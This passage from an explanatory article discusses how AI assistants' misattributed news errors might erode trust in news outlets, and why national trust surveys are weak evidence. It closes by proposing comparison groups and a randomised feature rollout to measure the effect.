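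Real local newspapers face a more immediate risk of confusion. In May 2026, a political publisher registered the website of *The Alaska Independent*, and the *Juneau Independent*, a local news outlet, had to explain that the two were unrelated. Even if a chatbot correctly cites *The Alaska Independent*, a reader who half remembers the name could easily attribute the partisan site's claims to the *Juneau Independent* and blame it for them.

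### Why falling trust in news is weak evidence

If all these mechanisms were strong, trust in news should fall. Annual surveys such as the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* can show whether it does, but a fall wouldn't show that assistants were responsible, because trust was falling in the US long before they existed. Rasul and colleagues cite polling that shows trust in the media has fallen among both Democrats and Republicans since 1972. They also cite a 2024 survey in which 78% of Democrats but only 40% of Republicans trusted national news organisations, a gap that chatbots can't have caused.

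The effect would also be hard to detect in national surveys. In a country with 50 million adults, 500,000 people would have to stop trusting a newspaper for its rating to fall by one percentage point. At a rate of 1,200 readers blaming the newspaper per million answers that cite it, this would take more than 400 million answers, even if all those readers stopped trusting it and none was counted twice. An outlet as widely cited as the BBC might reach that number over several years. But a survey of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two points, so it could easily miss the change.

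Assistants could be doing harm even if trust is stable. Their errors might lower trust while something else, such as good coverage of an election, raises it by the same amount.

Researchers therefore need a comparison group. They could compare people who use assistants with people who don't, but the two groups differ in age, politics and much else, and may react differently to the same events. It would help to compare outlets as well. Suppose that over a year, trust changes like this:

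| | Outlet that assistants often misquote | Similar outlet that they rarely cite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use assistants | −6 points | −5 points | −1 point |
| People who don't | −4 points | −4 points | 0 points |

The often-misquoted outlet lost six points among users, but misattributed errors can plausibly explain only one of those points. The rarely cited outlet lost nearly as much among the same people, so most of the fall must have some other cause.

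Even this comparison could miss part of the harm, because one false headline might make people trust all news less. The rarely cited outlet would then lose trust too, and the calculation would treat that loss as unrelated. An AI company could get a much clearer answer by delaying the launch of a news feature for a randomly chosen group of users, then surveying both groups a few months later about several outlets and about news in general.
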